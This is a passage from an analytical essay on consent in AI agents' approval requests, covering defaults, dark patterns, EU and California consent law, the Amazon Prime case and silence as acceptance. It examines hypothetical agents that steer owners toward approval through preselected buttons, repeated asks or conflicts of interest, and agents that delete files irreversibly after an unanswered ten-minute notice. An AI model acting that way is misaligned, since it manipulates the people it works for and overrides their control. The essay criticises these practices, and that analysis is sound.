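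All these averages could be too high if researchers publish successes more often than failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this for defaults, but they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary so much. The wider dispute is about nudges, which are changes to choice architecture that steer people without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, with 0.62 for defaults. They acknowledged some publication bias and estimated that a moderate amount would reduce the overall average to about 0.31.

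*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The paper found strong evidence that nudges which only provide information have no effect on average. For "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0 to 0.43 and the evidence was inconclusive. The title therefore overstates the result for this category, and the paper did not analyse defaults separately. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also obtained averages near zero but named defaults as an exception. It cited Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so the exception isn't independent support.

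Other critics, including the blog Data Colada, object to averaging such different interventions at all. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a reply on behalf of Maier and colleagues, accepted that the variation between studies is important. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains how the near-zero average arises. The correction models assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since few published effects are negative, the models estimate that many negative ones went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a great deal. Even under the models' assumptions, the average among positive effects is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

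Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, gives a more pessimistic reading, summarising a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses. The synthesis found that the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and it found no reliable way to tell which nudges work.

Direct comparisons of opposite defaults are more relevant to approval requests than an average that includes studies of energy bills and cafeteria portions. Madrian and Shea's result comes from company records and is far too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't predict how much a preselected button will change approvals in a particular product. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent default effects, which is a good reason for developers to measure the effect in their own products.

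### How an agent's request can favour approval

A preselected "Approve" button can influence people in all three ways that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe. It also records approval from people who press Enter out of habit or while typing something else.

An option list can steer the owner even when nothing is preselected. Suppose the agent offers to delete old-backups now, delete it tonight, or delete everything in it except the newest three files. The owner can choose when and how much to delete, but not whether to delete. The list omits ways to save money while keeping the files, such as compressing them or moving them to cheaper storage. It should include at least one realistic alternative to the agent's plan, as well as the option of changing nothing, and state what changing nothing would cost.

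A "recommended" label makes the recommendation visible, so the owner can question it more easily than a preselected button. The label can still mislead if the owner takes it as advice about the whole business when the agent has only compared storage prices. The owner can better judge how far to rely on the recommendation if the label gives its basis and limits, as in "Recommended because it meets the Friday target; audit needs not checked".

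The consequences of refusing also matter. If "No" ends the session and discards two hours of work, the owner has to choose between deleting the folder and losing that work. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish refusing a single action from refusing an approach. The owner could then say "Leave this folder alone", and the agent would continue with the others, or "Don't delete anything", and it would look for other savings. The sample prompt from Anthropic described earlier has three versions of "yes" and one "no", so users can specify what kind of approval they are giving but not what kind of refusal.

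Sometimes refusing does end the task. For example, an agent cannot buy a train ticket if the user refuses to approve the payment. The software should then save the work so far and tell the user that it has.

Repeated requests can also turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose an owner who doesn't want the deletion has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake each time the agent asks. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one approval in *n* requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five requests and 65% after ten. Real answers aren't independent, because an annoyed owner may give in sooner or block the agent. But if the agent can ask again after every refusal, it needs only one mistaken approval to delete the files. A refusal should therefore stand until the owner reopens the question or something relevant changes. If the agent asks again, it should mention the earlier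 refusal and explain what is different.

Designers must therefore make refusing as easy as approving, with no more steps, an equally visible button and no extra explanation required. The rest of the task must also remain workable after a refusal.

### People supervising agents on manipulative websites

An agent also encounters other companies' defaults while it works. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study of agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 test websites. Each contained one dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

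Six agents, all now well behind the best available, first ran without supervision. One site had a preselected box that shared the user's information. All four agents built on general-purpose models left it ticked, though two of them had noted in their reasoning that it was already ticked. The two commercial agents designed for operating computers paused to ask the user.

In the second part of the study, 22 people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, the agent that had done best, on the other eight. They supervised it by watching recordings, where letting the video play counted as approval and skipping it counted as refusal. On ten of the 16 sites, supervision raised the share of people who avoided the dark pattern. It lowered the share on two sites, and on the other four everyone avoided the pattern either way. The table shows the five patterns that people working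 alone found hardest to avoid.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only appears to be required | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gains may also be smaller in ordinary use. Participants often avoided a trick without recognising it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They lost nothing by skipping a video, but refusing a real purchase would mean starting again or going without the product. Operator had paused to ask the user on all five of these sites when it ran unsupervised, so pausing for confirmation evidently does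 not remove the problem.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be smaller than the others.

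Operator asked for approval before placing an order, and participants almost always checked these requests. But by then it had already chosen among the products, and participants were frustrated that it had not consulted them. One wanted to see the top three options and decide. A confirmation just before payment lets users stop the purchase but comes too late to involve them in choosing what to buy. Similarly, the firm's agent can decide on its own that deleting a folder is the best way to cut the bill, and only then ask for approval.

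Tang and colleagues recommend that agents ask when there are several reasonable options, and that confirmations show which options the agent considered and which parts of the page it inspected. Asking every time would create too many requests, so an agent should ask only when the user's preferences could change the result.

### Whether a steered choice can be consent

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in their book *Nudge* (2008), argue that steering people is often acceptable. Designers influence choices whether they intend to or not, because every list has an order and every form has some result if left blank. Thaler and Sunstein think designers may as well steer people towards what those people would judge to be good for them, provided that nobody loses an option and avoiding the nudge takes little effort or money. For example, someone who dislikes the company's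 pension plan can leave it with a phone call.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum object to manipulation, which they define as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Unlike someone under threat, a manipulated person doesn't know that someone is pressing them, so they can't take the pressure into account or resist it. On this account, an option that is easy to refuse gives little protection to someone who doesn't realise they are being steered.

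The two sides disagree about whether an easy exit is enough. The organ donation experiment favours the critics, since leaving the default took one click and 40% of people still followed whichever default they had. But a default is not always hidden, and the owner can see that "Yes" is preselected even if they don't notice its effect on them. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review of Nudge Research Using VOSviewer* cites work that divides the problem into how much effort people should have to make to protect their freedom of choice, how much concealment is tolerable, and how closely the designer's goals must match people's own. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* adds that disclosing the designer's intent also affects a default's legitimacy.

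The request with a preselected "Yes" and three screens for refusing is objectionable on both accounts, but for different reasons. Thaler and Sunstein would object to the three screens because refusing is no longer easy. The screens are not hidden from an owner who tries to refuse, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would object more to the preselected button, if the designer is counting on owners to press Enter without thinking.

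The accounts can lead to different conclusions if the designer removes the extra screens but keeps "Yes" preselected. Thaler and Sunstein could accept this version if deletion served the owner's interests as the owner sees them. That is doubtful here, because the agent has been working towards a lower bill, while the owner also cares about the audit. Their critics could still call it manipulation. If the designer then added a line explaining why "Yes" was preselected, the influence would no longer be hidden, but an owner who pressed Enter by reflex would not have read the explanation.

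Thaler and Sunstein mainly defend steering people, which is a separate matter from whether those people have given permission. An employer may be right to enrol staff in a pension automatically, since they can leave later and most will be better off, even though many never decided to join. Permanently deleting a firm's records is harder to justify this way because the owner cannot reverse it. An owner who reads the request, wants the deletion and presses the preselected "Yes" has consented despite the default. The software records the same approval when an owner presses "Yes" by reflex, without consenting. EU data protection law avoids this uncertainty by not counting a pre-ticked box as consent.

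### Active choice and a default of not acting

Under active choice, the software preselects nothing and the person has to pick an answer. The answer is better evidence of a decision, but people can be made to choose when they don't have a view. When Virginia asked residents to decide about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. If an agent's software blocks all other work until the owner answers, an undecided owner may click whichever button clears the screen.

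If the default is not to act, the owner can leave the request unanswered and the files stay where they are. This default influences people too. In the organ donation experiment, 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, compared with 79% when they had to choose without a default, so a default of "no" probably blocks many actions that people would have approved. When an agent is asking, the action is usually only delayed, because the owner can still approve it later.

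Waiting for an answer is worthwhile if it costs less than acting without one. Suppose the owner would have approved 90% of the deletions they leave unanswered, and delaying a wanted deletion costs $90 in storage. Waiting then costs an average of $81 per unanswered request. Deleting without an answer costs an average of 10% of the damage from an unwanted deletion, so it is cheaper only if that damage is below $810. Reconstructing a year of ledgers before an audit could easily cost more. Acting may be better when delay is the greater danger, as when an agent could block an attack on the firm's network. The owner should give standing permission for such cases in advance, so that the agent acts on the owner's decision.

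Active choice and a default of not acting work well together. The owner's screen can show three buttons of equal size with none preselected: "Delete the folder", "Keep the ledgers and delete the rest" and "Keep everything and look for other savings". Each takes one click. Until the owner answers, the agent leaves the folder untouched and continues with the rest of the storage account.

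## Consent obtained through manipulative design

Companies have relied on recorded clicks to track people, sell their data and charge their cards, so courts and regulators have had to decide when a click counts as consent. Some rules give a click no effect if manipulative design produced it, while others let the click count but punish the company for the design. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules for companies whose interests oppose those of the person clicking, whereas the firm's agent is supposed to work for the owner whose approval it requests.

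### Consent in European data protection law

Under Article 4(11) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Article 7 adds further conditions:

- The organisation using the data must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
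- A request for consent inside a longer document must be clearly distinguishable from the rest.
- Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.
- Anyone assessing whether consent was free must consider whether the organisation made a service conditional on data use that the service did not need.

Recital 32, part of the preamble that explains the articles, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. Choosing technical settings can count under the recital, so a person may be able to consent in advance by configuring software.

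The leading case on pre-ticked boxes concerns an online lottery run by the German company Planet49. The entry page had two checkboxes. Entrants had to tick the first, which let other companies contact them with advertising. The second was already ticked and let a tracking service use cookies to follow them across its partners' websites, though entrants could untick it and still take part. On 1 October 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a box the user must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent (Etteldorf, 2019, *Court of Justice of the European Union*). According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), the Court reasoned that a user might leave the tick in place without reading the text beside it, so nobody can establish objectively whether that user consented. The Court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies, because consent must relate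 specifically to the data use in question.

The Court based its ruling on the lack of evidence of consent. Entrants who agreed to the cookies left the same record as entrants who never noticed the box, so the record could not prove that any of them had consented. The Court did not find that entrants objected to the cookies, and some probably had no objection.

A second ruling, *Orange România* (2020), more closely resembles the case of an agent filling in a form for someone. Sales staff at a phone company ticked a box stating that the customer agreed to the company keeping a copy of their identity document, and the customer then signed the contract. Customers who refused had to complete an extra form. The Court held that a box ticked by the company's staff before signature does not demonstrate consent, and that the extra form could unduly affect the freedom to refuse.

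Consent must also be specific. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 6(1)(a) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that blanket consent to every conceivable use is invalid and that an organisation with several purposes must ask for consent to each one separately.

These rules do not directly govern most approval requests. GDPR consent comes from the person the data describes, so the firm's owner cannot give it for clients named in the ledgers. Deleting the firm's own accounts may not require GDPR consent. Designers of approval requests can still borrow the standards.

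### California's rule and the EU's platform rules

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through dark patterns "does not constitute consent", a rule the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has quoted in a reminder to businesses. The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. According to an analysis on JD Supra, an interface can qualify even if the business never intended to deceive anyone.

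The state's regulations turn this into a more concrete test called symmetry in choice. The path to a more privacy-protective option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to a less protective one. A banner offering "Accept all" and "More information" fails because accepting takes one click and refusing takes at least two, while a banner offering "Accept all" and "Decline all" passes. In March 2025 the regulator fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that required two steps to refuse and one to accept.

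Later amendments added examples that could apply to many agents' approval screens. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, a business may be using a dark pattern if it makes the "yes" button larger or more colourful than the "no" button, or treats closing a pop-up as acceptance.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's paid blue checkmark deceived users. But a breach of Article 25 does not by itself cancel what a user agreed to.

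The ban is also narrow. It covers online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban excludes practices already governed by the GDPR or by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. A program that manages one firm's storage account is not an online platform, so Article 25 would not apply to its approval screen.

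### Acceptance rates under three designs

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how much design changes people's answers. They led nearly 2,000 US adults to believe they were accepting or refusing a real identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly. Each participant saw one of three designs. The last column estimates what share of acceptances depended on the design, using the same calculation as for defaults earlier.

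| Design | What participants saw | Accepted | Acceptances that depended on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% | – |
| Mild | A preselected, "recommended" acceptance beside "Other options", then a loaded question and a request for a reason | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive | The mild design, then screens about identity theft with enforced waiting and a confusingly worded last question | 41.9% | 73% |

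As with defaults, the estimate assumes that the design deterred nobody. The aggressive design made participants angry, so it probably deterred some of them, in which case the true share is higher.

The mild design more than doubled acceptance without provoking the same anger, so a lack of complaints does not show that a company's design is fair. Participants with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. A higher monthly price did not significantly reduce acceptance. In a second large experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not increase acceptance.

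Few participants wanted this plan, whereas people want most of what their own agents propose. That makes the effect of a bad design harder to see in approval rates. Suppose users would approve 90% of an agent's requests on a neutral screen and 98% on a biased one. The biased screen turns eight of every ten refusals into approvals, even though only about 8% of all its approvals depend on the design. Developers should therefore measure how many refusals remain when the design changes, in addition to the overall approval rate.

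### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for enrolling customers in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. For subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels, the Act requires sellers to disclose the material terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

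The complaint described checkout screens that interrupted a purchase to offer Prime. A prominent button advertised free delivery and enrolled the customer. To continue without joining, the customer had to click a less visible link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free delivery". The price and automatic renewal appeared in smaller print. In some versions, the button that completed the purchase did not clearly state that it also started a membership. Cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages, through a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

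Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the case in May 2024. On 17 September 2025, days before trial, he ruled that the Act covered Prime and that Amazon had broken it by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing the membership's terms. He left the jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple.

Amazon settled on 25 September, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to add a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling as easy as joining. The case therefore produced no ruling that these screens invalidated consent, but the judge's finding on timing is firm and applies well to agents. An agent that fills in payment details before explaining the charge would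 repeat the same fault.

Amazon had to automatically refund up to $51 to each customer who had enrolled through one of the challenged screens and then hardly used Prime. Clicks alone did not show who had joined willingly, so the parties used the screen and the customer's later behaviour as evidence, without establishing what each customer had been thinking.

### Whether consumer law fits an agent

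The main argument against applying consumer law to approval requests is that the firm's owner wants the agent's advice about storage, whereas a shopper at a checkout has not asked for advice about Prime. An adviser with good reasons to recommend an action should argue for it, and a rule that treats persuasion as suspect would make the adviser less useful. The owner is also running a business rather than shopping, and deleting a folder is not a purchase. In other areas of law, courts are beginning to treat agents as extensions of their users. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a US appeals court ruling that lifted an injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held, on the record before it, that the user directing the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under US computer-access law.

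A request for approval can distort a person's choice even if nobody gains from it. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing tasks may unintentionally teach it to use whatever wording gets approvals. People may also be less guarded with their own agent than with a seller. For these reasons, the tests that do not depend on a hostile motive are worth keeping.

California's test looks at a design's effect on choice and does not require intent. Similarly, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority explains in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that its enforcement depends on how a design affects consumers' decisions, not on whether the technology is new. But accurate information also changes decisions. Telling the owner that a folder contains 38 ledgers will reduce approvals, and nobody would call that manipulation. A developer should therefore hold the facts constant and vary only the presentation,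 as Luguri and Strahilevitz did in their neutral condition. If changing only the buttons raises approvals, the extra approvals are suspect.

The symmetry principle can also be applied to an agent's approval requests, provided that designers work out which option protects the user. California's rule restricts obstacles only to the protective choice. Requiring the owner to type a folder's name before permanently deleting it is therefore consistent with the rule, but requiring three screens to refuse the deletion is not. When neither answer is clearly safer, the best rule is to require equal effort for both. For example, refusing a security update leaves the firm exposed, but approving it may break the accounting software.

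The specificity test still applies because it concerns what the person agreed to, not why someone asked. If a single button deletes old backups, changes the storage plan and emails the client, the owner may want only one of the three. Separate requests for every file would be worse, and under recital 32, requests should not disrupt a service unnecessarily. A sensible rule is to request approval separately when a reasonable owner might approve one part and refuse another.

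The GDPR's burden of proof is just as useful for agents. Whoever relies on an approval should have to prove that the person gave it, because the developer controls the approval screen and the log.

Other tests are poorly suited to an agent's approval requests. California's objection to a more prominent "yes" makes sense for buttons, but an agent should be free to recommend an answer in its text and give its reasons. Article 7's concern with conditional services is also much less relevant, because an agent usually needs the approved action to complete the task. It still applies to an agent that refuses to finish the accounts until the owner agrees to an unrelated deletion. Easy withdrawal works for a standing permission but cannot recover a deleted file. Rules that depend on a trader, a consumer and a sale do not apply when a business owner approves a change to the firm's own files, although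 that change may do more harm than an unwanted subscription.

### Agents that answer merchants' requests

Agents also answer consent requests from other companies' websites on behalf of their users. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. Consumers must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. Busch also finds that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to agents acting for them.

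Tang and colleagues found that agents can fail to untick a box that shares their user's information. Under the reasoning in *Planet49*, the company cannot treat that box as the user's consent, because neither the user nor the agent did anything to give it. The case is harder when an agent ticks an empty box, because the agent has taken an affirmative step but the user may not know about it. Recital 32 accepts consent given through technical settings, so one possible solution is for the user to instruct the agent in advance to accept or refuse particular uses of data. An instruction to "buy the cheapest trash bags" would be too general to count as consent to tracking.

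### When the developer or a merchant gains

It is harder to argue that an agent is on its user's side if someone else profits from the user's approval. Suppose the storage company supplies the firm's agent. The owner asks the agent to cut the bill, and it proposes the company's new archive plan without mentioning a cheaper rival. The owner may not realise that the agent's recommendation is also a seller's offer.

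The CMA lists this as the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and warns that personalisation could make steering harder for consumers to notice. It believes an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests probably breaks existing law. According to the law firm Cripps, the CMA's guidance calls for businesses to build consent and fairness into agents from the start, and the regulator will not accept an agent's autonomy as a mitigating factor. Fines can reach 10% of global annual turnover, according to Reed Smith, another law firm.

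The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that a blacklist of ten dark patterns includes pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

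Article 26 covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose between confirming every contract, confirming only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, and confirming none. Dolejš's Czech news report, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that an agent asking for confirmation would first have to give basic information, including the price and the merchant's identity.

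If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26 would require the agent to disclose this and obtain confirmation regardless of the setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 compares the clause to an agent's duty of loyalty and notes that it would allow full autonomy only for agents without conflicts.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work of protection to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome several of its provisions but leave open whether it can provide strong protection in relation to AI agents.

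The conflict clause relies on a confirmation screen in exactly the cases where the provider has a reason to make the screen persuasive. Disclosure alone may not counteract this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers were human, so software may behave differently, but users' failure to discount advice enough is a human weakness that a better model would not remove.

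The proposal also leaves out gains that do not come from a merchant. For example, a developer that charges by usage earns more when users approve more work, even when that work, such as a deletion or a long computing job, involves no new contract.

The law of human agents requires more than disclosure. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law, a principal's consent excuses a conflict of interest only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and otherwise deals fairly. The consent must also concern a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. For the archive plan, this would mean telling the owner that the agent's maker sells it and including at least one realistic option from which the maker earns nothing. It would not be enough to show "This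 agent may receive commissions" once during installation.

### Judging the approval by its screen

An approval should count only if the design of the request would let an unwilling person refuse. *Planet49* and the Amazon refunds both point to this rule. So that the rule can be applied, the software should save the request as the person saw it, including the wording, the order and size of the buttons, and anything preselected. It should also save the number of steps needed to refuse, any earlier refusals, and anyone who stood to gain from the approval, because a log entry reading "approved by user" contains none of this information.

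The rule will reject some genuine consents. Before the agent acts, correcting such a mistake takes one more question. If the firm's software finds that the owner approved the deletion by pressing a preselected "Yes", it should hold the deletion and send the owner the version of the request with three equal buttons. If the agent has already deleted the files, the company that designed the screen should have to prove that the owner agreed, and the click alone should not be enough.

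## Silence and deadlines treated as approval

A fair approval screen does not protect an owner who doesn't see it in time. At 3:00 on Wednesday afternoon, the firm's agent writes, "I will permanently delete old-backups at 3:10 unless you object." The owner is meeting a client and reads the message at 3:25, after the agent has deleted the folder. The log records that the agent gave notice and nobody objected.

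This arrangement is a negative option, in which one side treats the other's failure to object as acceptance. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) applies the term to sales where a customer's silence counts as consent to a charge. The agent likewise treats silence as consent, but to a deletion rather than a charge.

### Between asking first and reporting afterwards

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7, it does the job and then tells the person.

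The ten-minute message is meant to work like level 6 but doesn't give the owner "plenty of time". A version of the scale that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 describes this level as a restricted time to veto, which fits the message better. But an owner who reads the message at 3:25 has no control, just as at level 7. The level therefore depends on both how the developer configured the software and when the owner looks at the screen.

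Levels 5 and 6 differ most when a message goes unread, because the agent leaves the files where they are at level 5 but deletes them at level 6.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, opposes giving operators only a short time to veto a computer's choice of target. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* warns that this leaves no room for deliberation and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. ICRAC also rejects designs in which the computer picks a target and the operator only has to approve it. It cites an experiment on directing Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators using such a design were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Requiring explicit approval does not guarantee careful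 review, but it does prevent the system from acting while the operator is absent.

### How much silence reveals

Suppose that 80% of owners who receive the agent's message would agree to the deletion if they thought about it. Of those who agree, 90% don't reply. Of those who object, 70% don't reply either, because they are busy, asleep or away from their screens. Among 100 owners, 72 of the 80 who agree are silent, and so are 14 of the 20 who object. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent owner agrees is:

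P(agree | silent) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.86 ≈ 84%

Before the deadline passed, the agent could already have estimated the probability of agreement at 80%. Ten minutes of silence raised that estimate to about 84%, because objectors are nearly as likely to be silent as everyone else. The agent deleted the files of 14 of the 20 owners who objected.

Silence becomes better evidence only if fewer objectors stay silent. The table keeps the other figures the same.

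| Objectors who stay silent | Silent owners who agree | Unwanted deletions per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.7% | 14 |
| 40% | 90.0% | 8 |
| 10% | 97.3% | 2 |
| 3.6% | 99.0% | 0.7 |

Missed messages limit how far a designer can move down this table. If 30% of owners don't see the message in time, and objectors are as likely to miss it as others, at least 30% of objectors will be silent. Silence then cannot raise the probability of agreement above about 92%. Allowing more time and checking that the owner has opened the message would help more than clearer wording or a larger "Stop" button, which cannot raise that limit.

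Whether 84% is good enough depends on the damage from a mistake. If delaying a wanted deletion costs $90, as in the earlier example, acting on silence saves 72 × $90 = $6,480 per 100 messages but causes 14 unwanted deletions. It pays only if each unwanted deletion costs less than about $463. Rebuilding a year of ledgers would cost more than that, while moving a folder back would take a few minutes.

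Silence is ambiguous even when an agent warns that it will count as approval, because the owner may not have read the message containing the warning. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, part of a classic American treatise on contracts, observes that silence can have many causes and remains ambiguous even when an offer states that no reply will mean yes.

### Simmons's conditions for tacit consent

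These probabilities concern what owners want, and consent requires more than that. In a 1976 paper, *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, the philosopher A. John Simmons examined when silence counts as consent. He was responding to John Locke's argument that people consent to a government by living in its territory. Simmons concluded that very few people have consented in this way, but he accepted that silence sometimes is consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the paper, gives his example of a company chairman who announces that the board will meet on Tuesday at 8 a.m. instead of at its usual Thursday time, and asks, "Any objections?" If the board members hear this clearly and say nothing, they have consented.

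Busbee (2023), in *Tacit Consent*, quotes the five conditions that Simmons sets. The agent's message fails the first two and leaves the others uncertain.

1. *It must be clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this.* The owner was in a meeting and did not know that anyone was waiting for an answer. Even an owner who glanced at the message could have taken it for a routine status report.
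2. *There must be a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person must know how to object.* Ten minutes is definite, but it is too short to find out whether the auditors need 38 ledger files. The message also doesn't explain whether to press a button or type a reply.
3. *The person must know when the chance to object ends.* "At 3:10" meets this condition for an owner who reads the message in time. "In ten minutes" would not, because the owner could not tell whether the period began when the agent sent the message or when it appeared on the phone.
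4. *Objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy.* One button on the owner's phone would pass. Having to go back to the office and log in would not.
5. *Objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences.* Simmons imagines a chairman who requires anyone objecting to cut off an arm. An agent that discards two hours of work after an objection probably passes this test, since the loss is annoying rather than extreme, but it still puts unfair pressure on the owner.

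A short deadline can be acceptable. The chairman's question meets all five conditions in a few seconds because the board members are in the room, the chairman can see that they are listening, and they already know whether they are free on Tuesday. The owner needs more time because the owner has to look up facts before answering.

Simmons also separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. A board member who dislikes the new time but is too embarrassed to object alone has still consented. Someone can also approve of a plan without consenting to it. An owner who often complains about paying to store old files has shown they might agree to delete them if asked, but Simmons does not count such behaviour as consent.

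The philosopher Joseph Raz is more explicit about the role of awareness. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz counts an omission as consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else may do. The owner who was talking to a client had no belief about the folder.

*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) defends a more permissive reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that the person really did consent. This is closer to how a busy firm works, where people often have to presume a colleague's agreement. But rebutting the presumption does little good if the agent has already destroyed the files. Davis's reading therefore suits actions that the owner can still reverse after objecting.

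### Silence as acceptance in contract law

Courts have long had to decide whether one person can turn another's silence into agreement. The best-known English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, but he thought the price was £30 and John thought it was 30 guineas (£31 10s). Felthouse wrote offering to split the difference and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine."

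John did not reply, but he told William Bindley, the auctioneer who was about to sell his farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley forgot and sold it for £33. The uncle sued Bindley, which he could do only if he already owned the horse. The court held that he did not, because John had never told his uncle that he accepted, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale on John unless he wrote to refuse.

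The judges accepted that John wanted his uncle to have the horse at the price offered, so their decision did not depend on doubt about his wishes. The case therefore supports Simmons's distinction between wanting something and permitting it. Its scope is limited because the dispute was with the auctioneer. Keating, one of the judges, remarked that a dispute between the uncle and the nephew would probably have been more difficult.

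American law follows the same general rule and lists the exceptions. Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of contract law, treats a failure to reply as acceptance in only three situations:

- The person takes the benefit of offered services, having had a reasonable chance to reject them and reason to know that the other side expected payment.
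- The other side has indicated that silence may count as acceptance, and the person stays silent intending to accept.
- Previous dealings or other circumstances make it reasonable to expect the person to give notice of a refusal.

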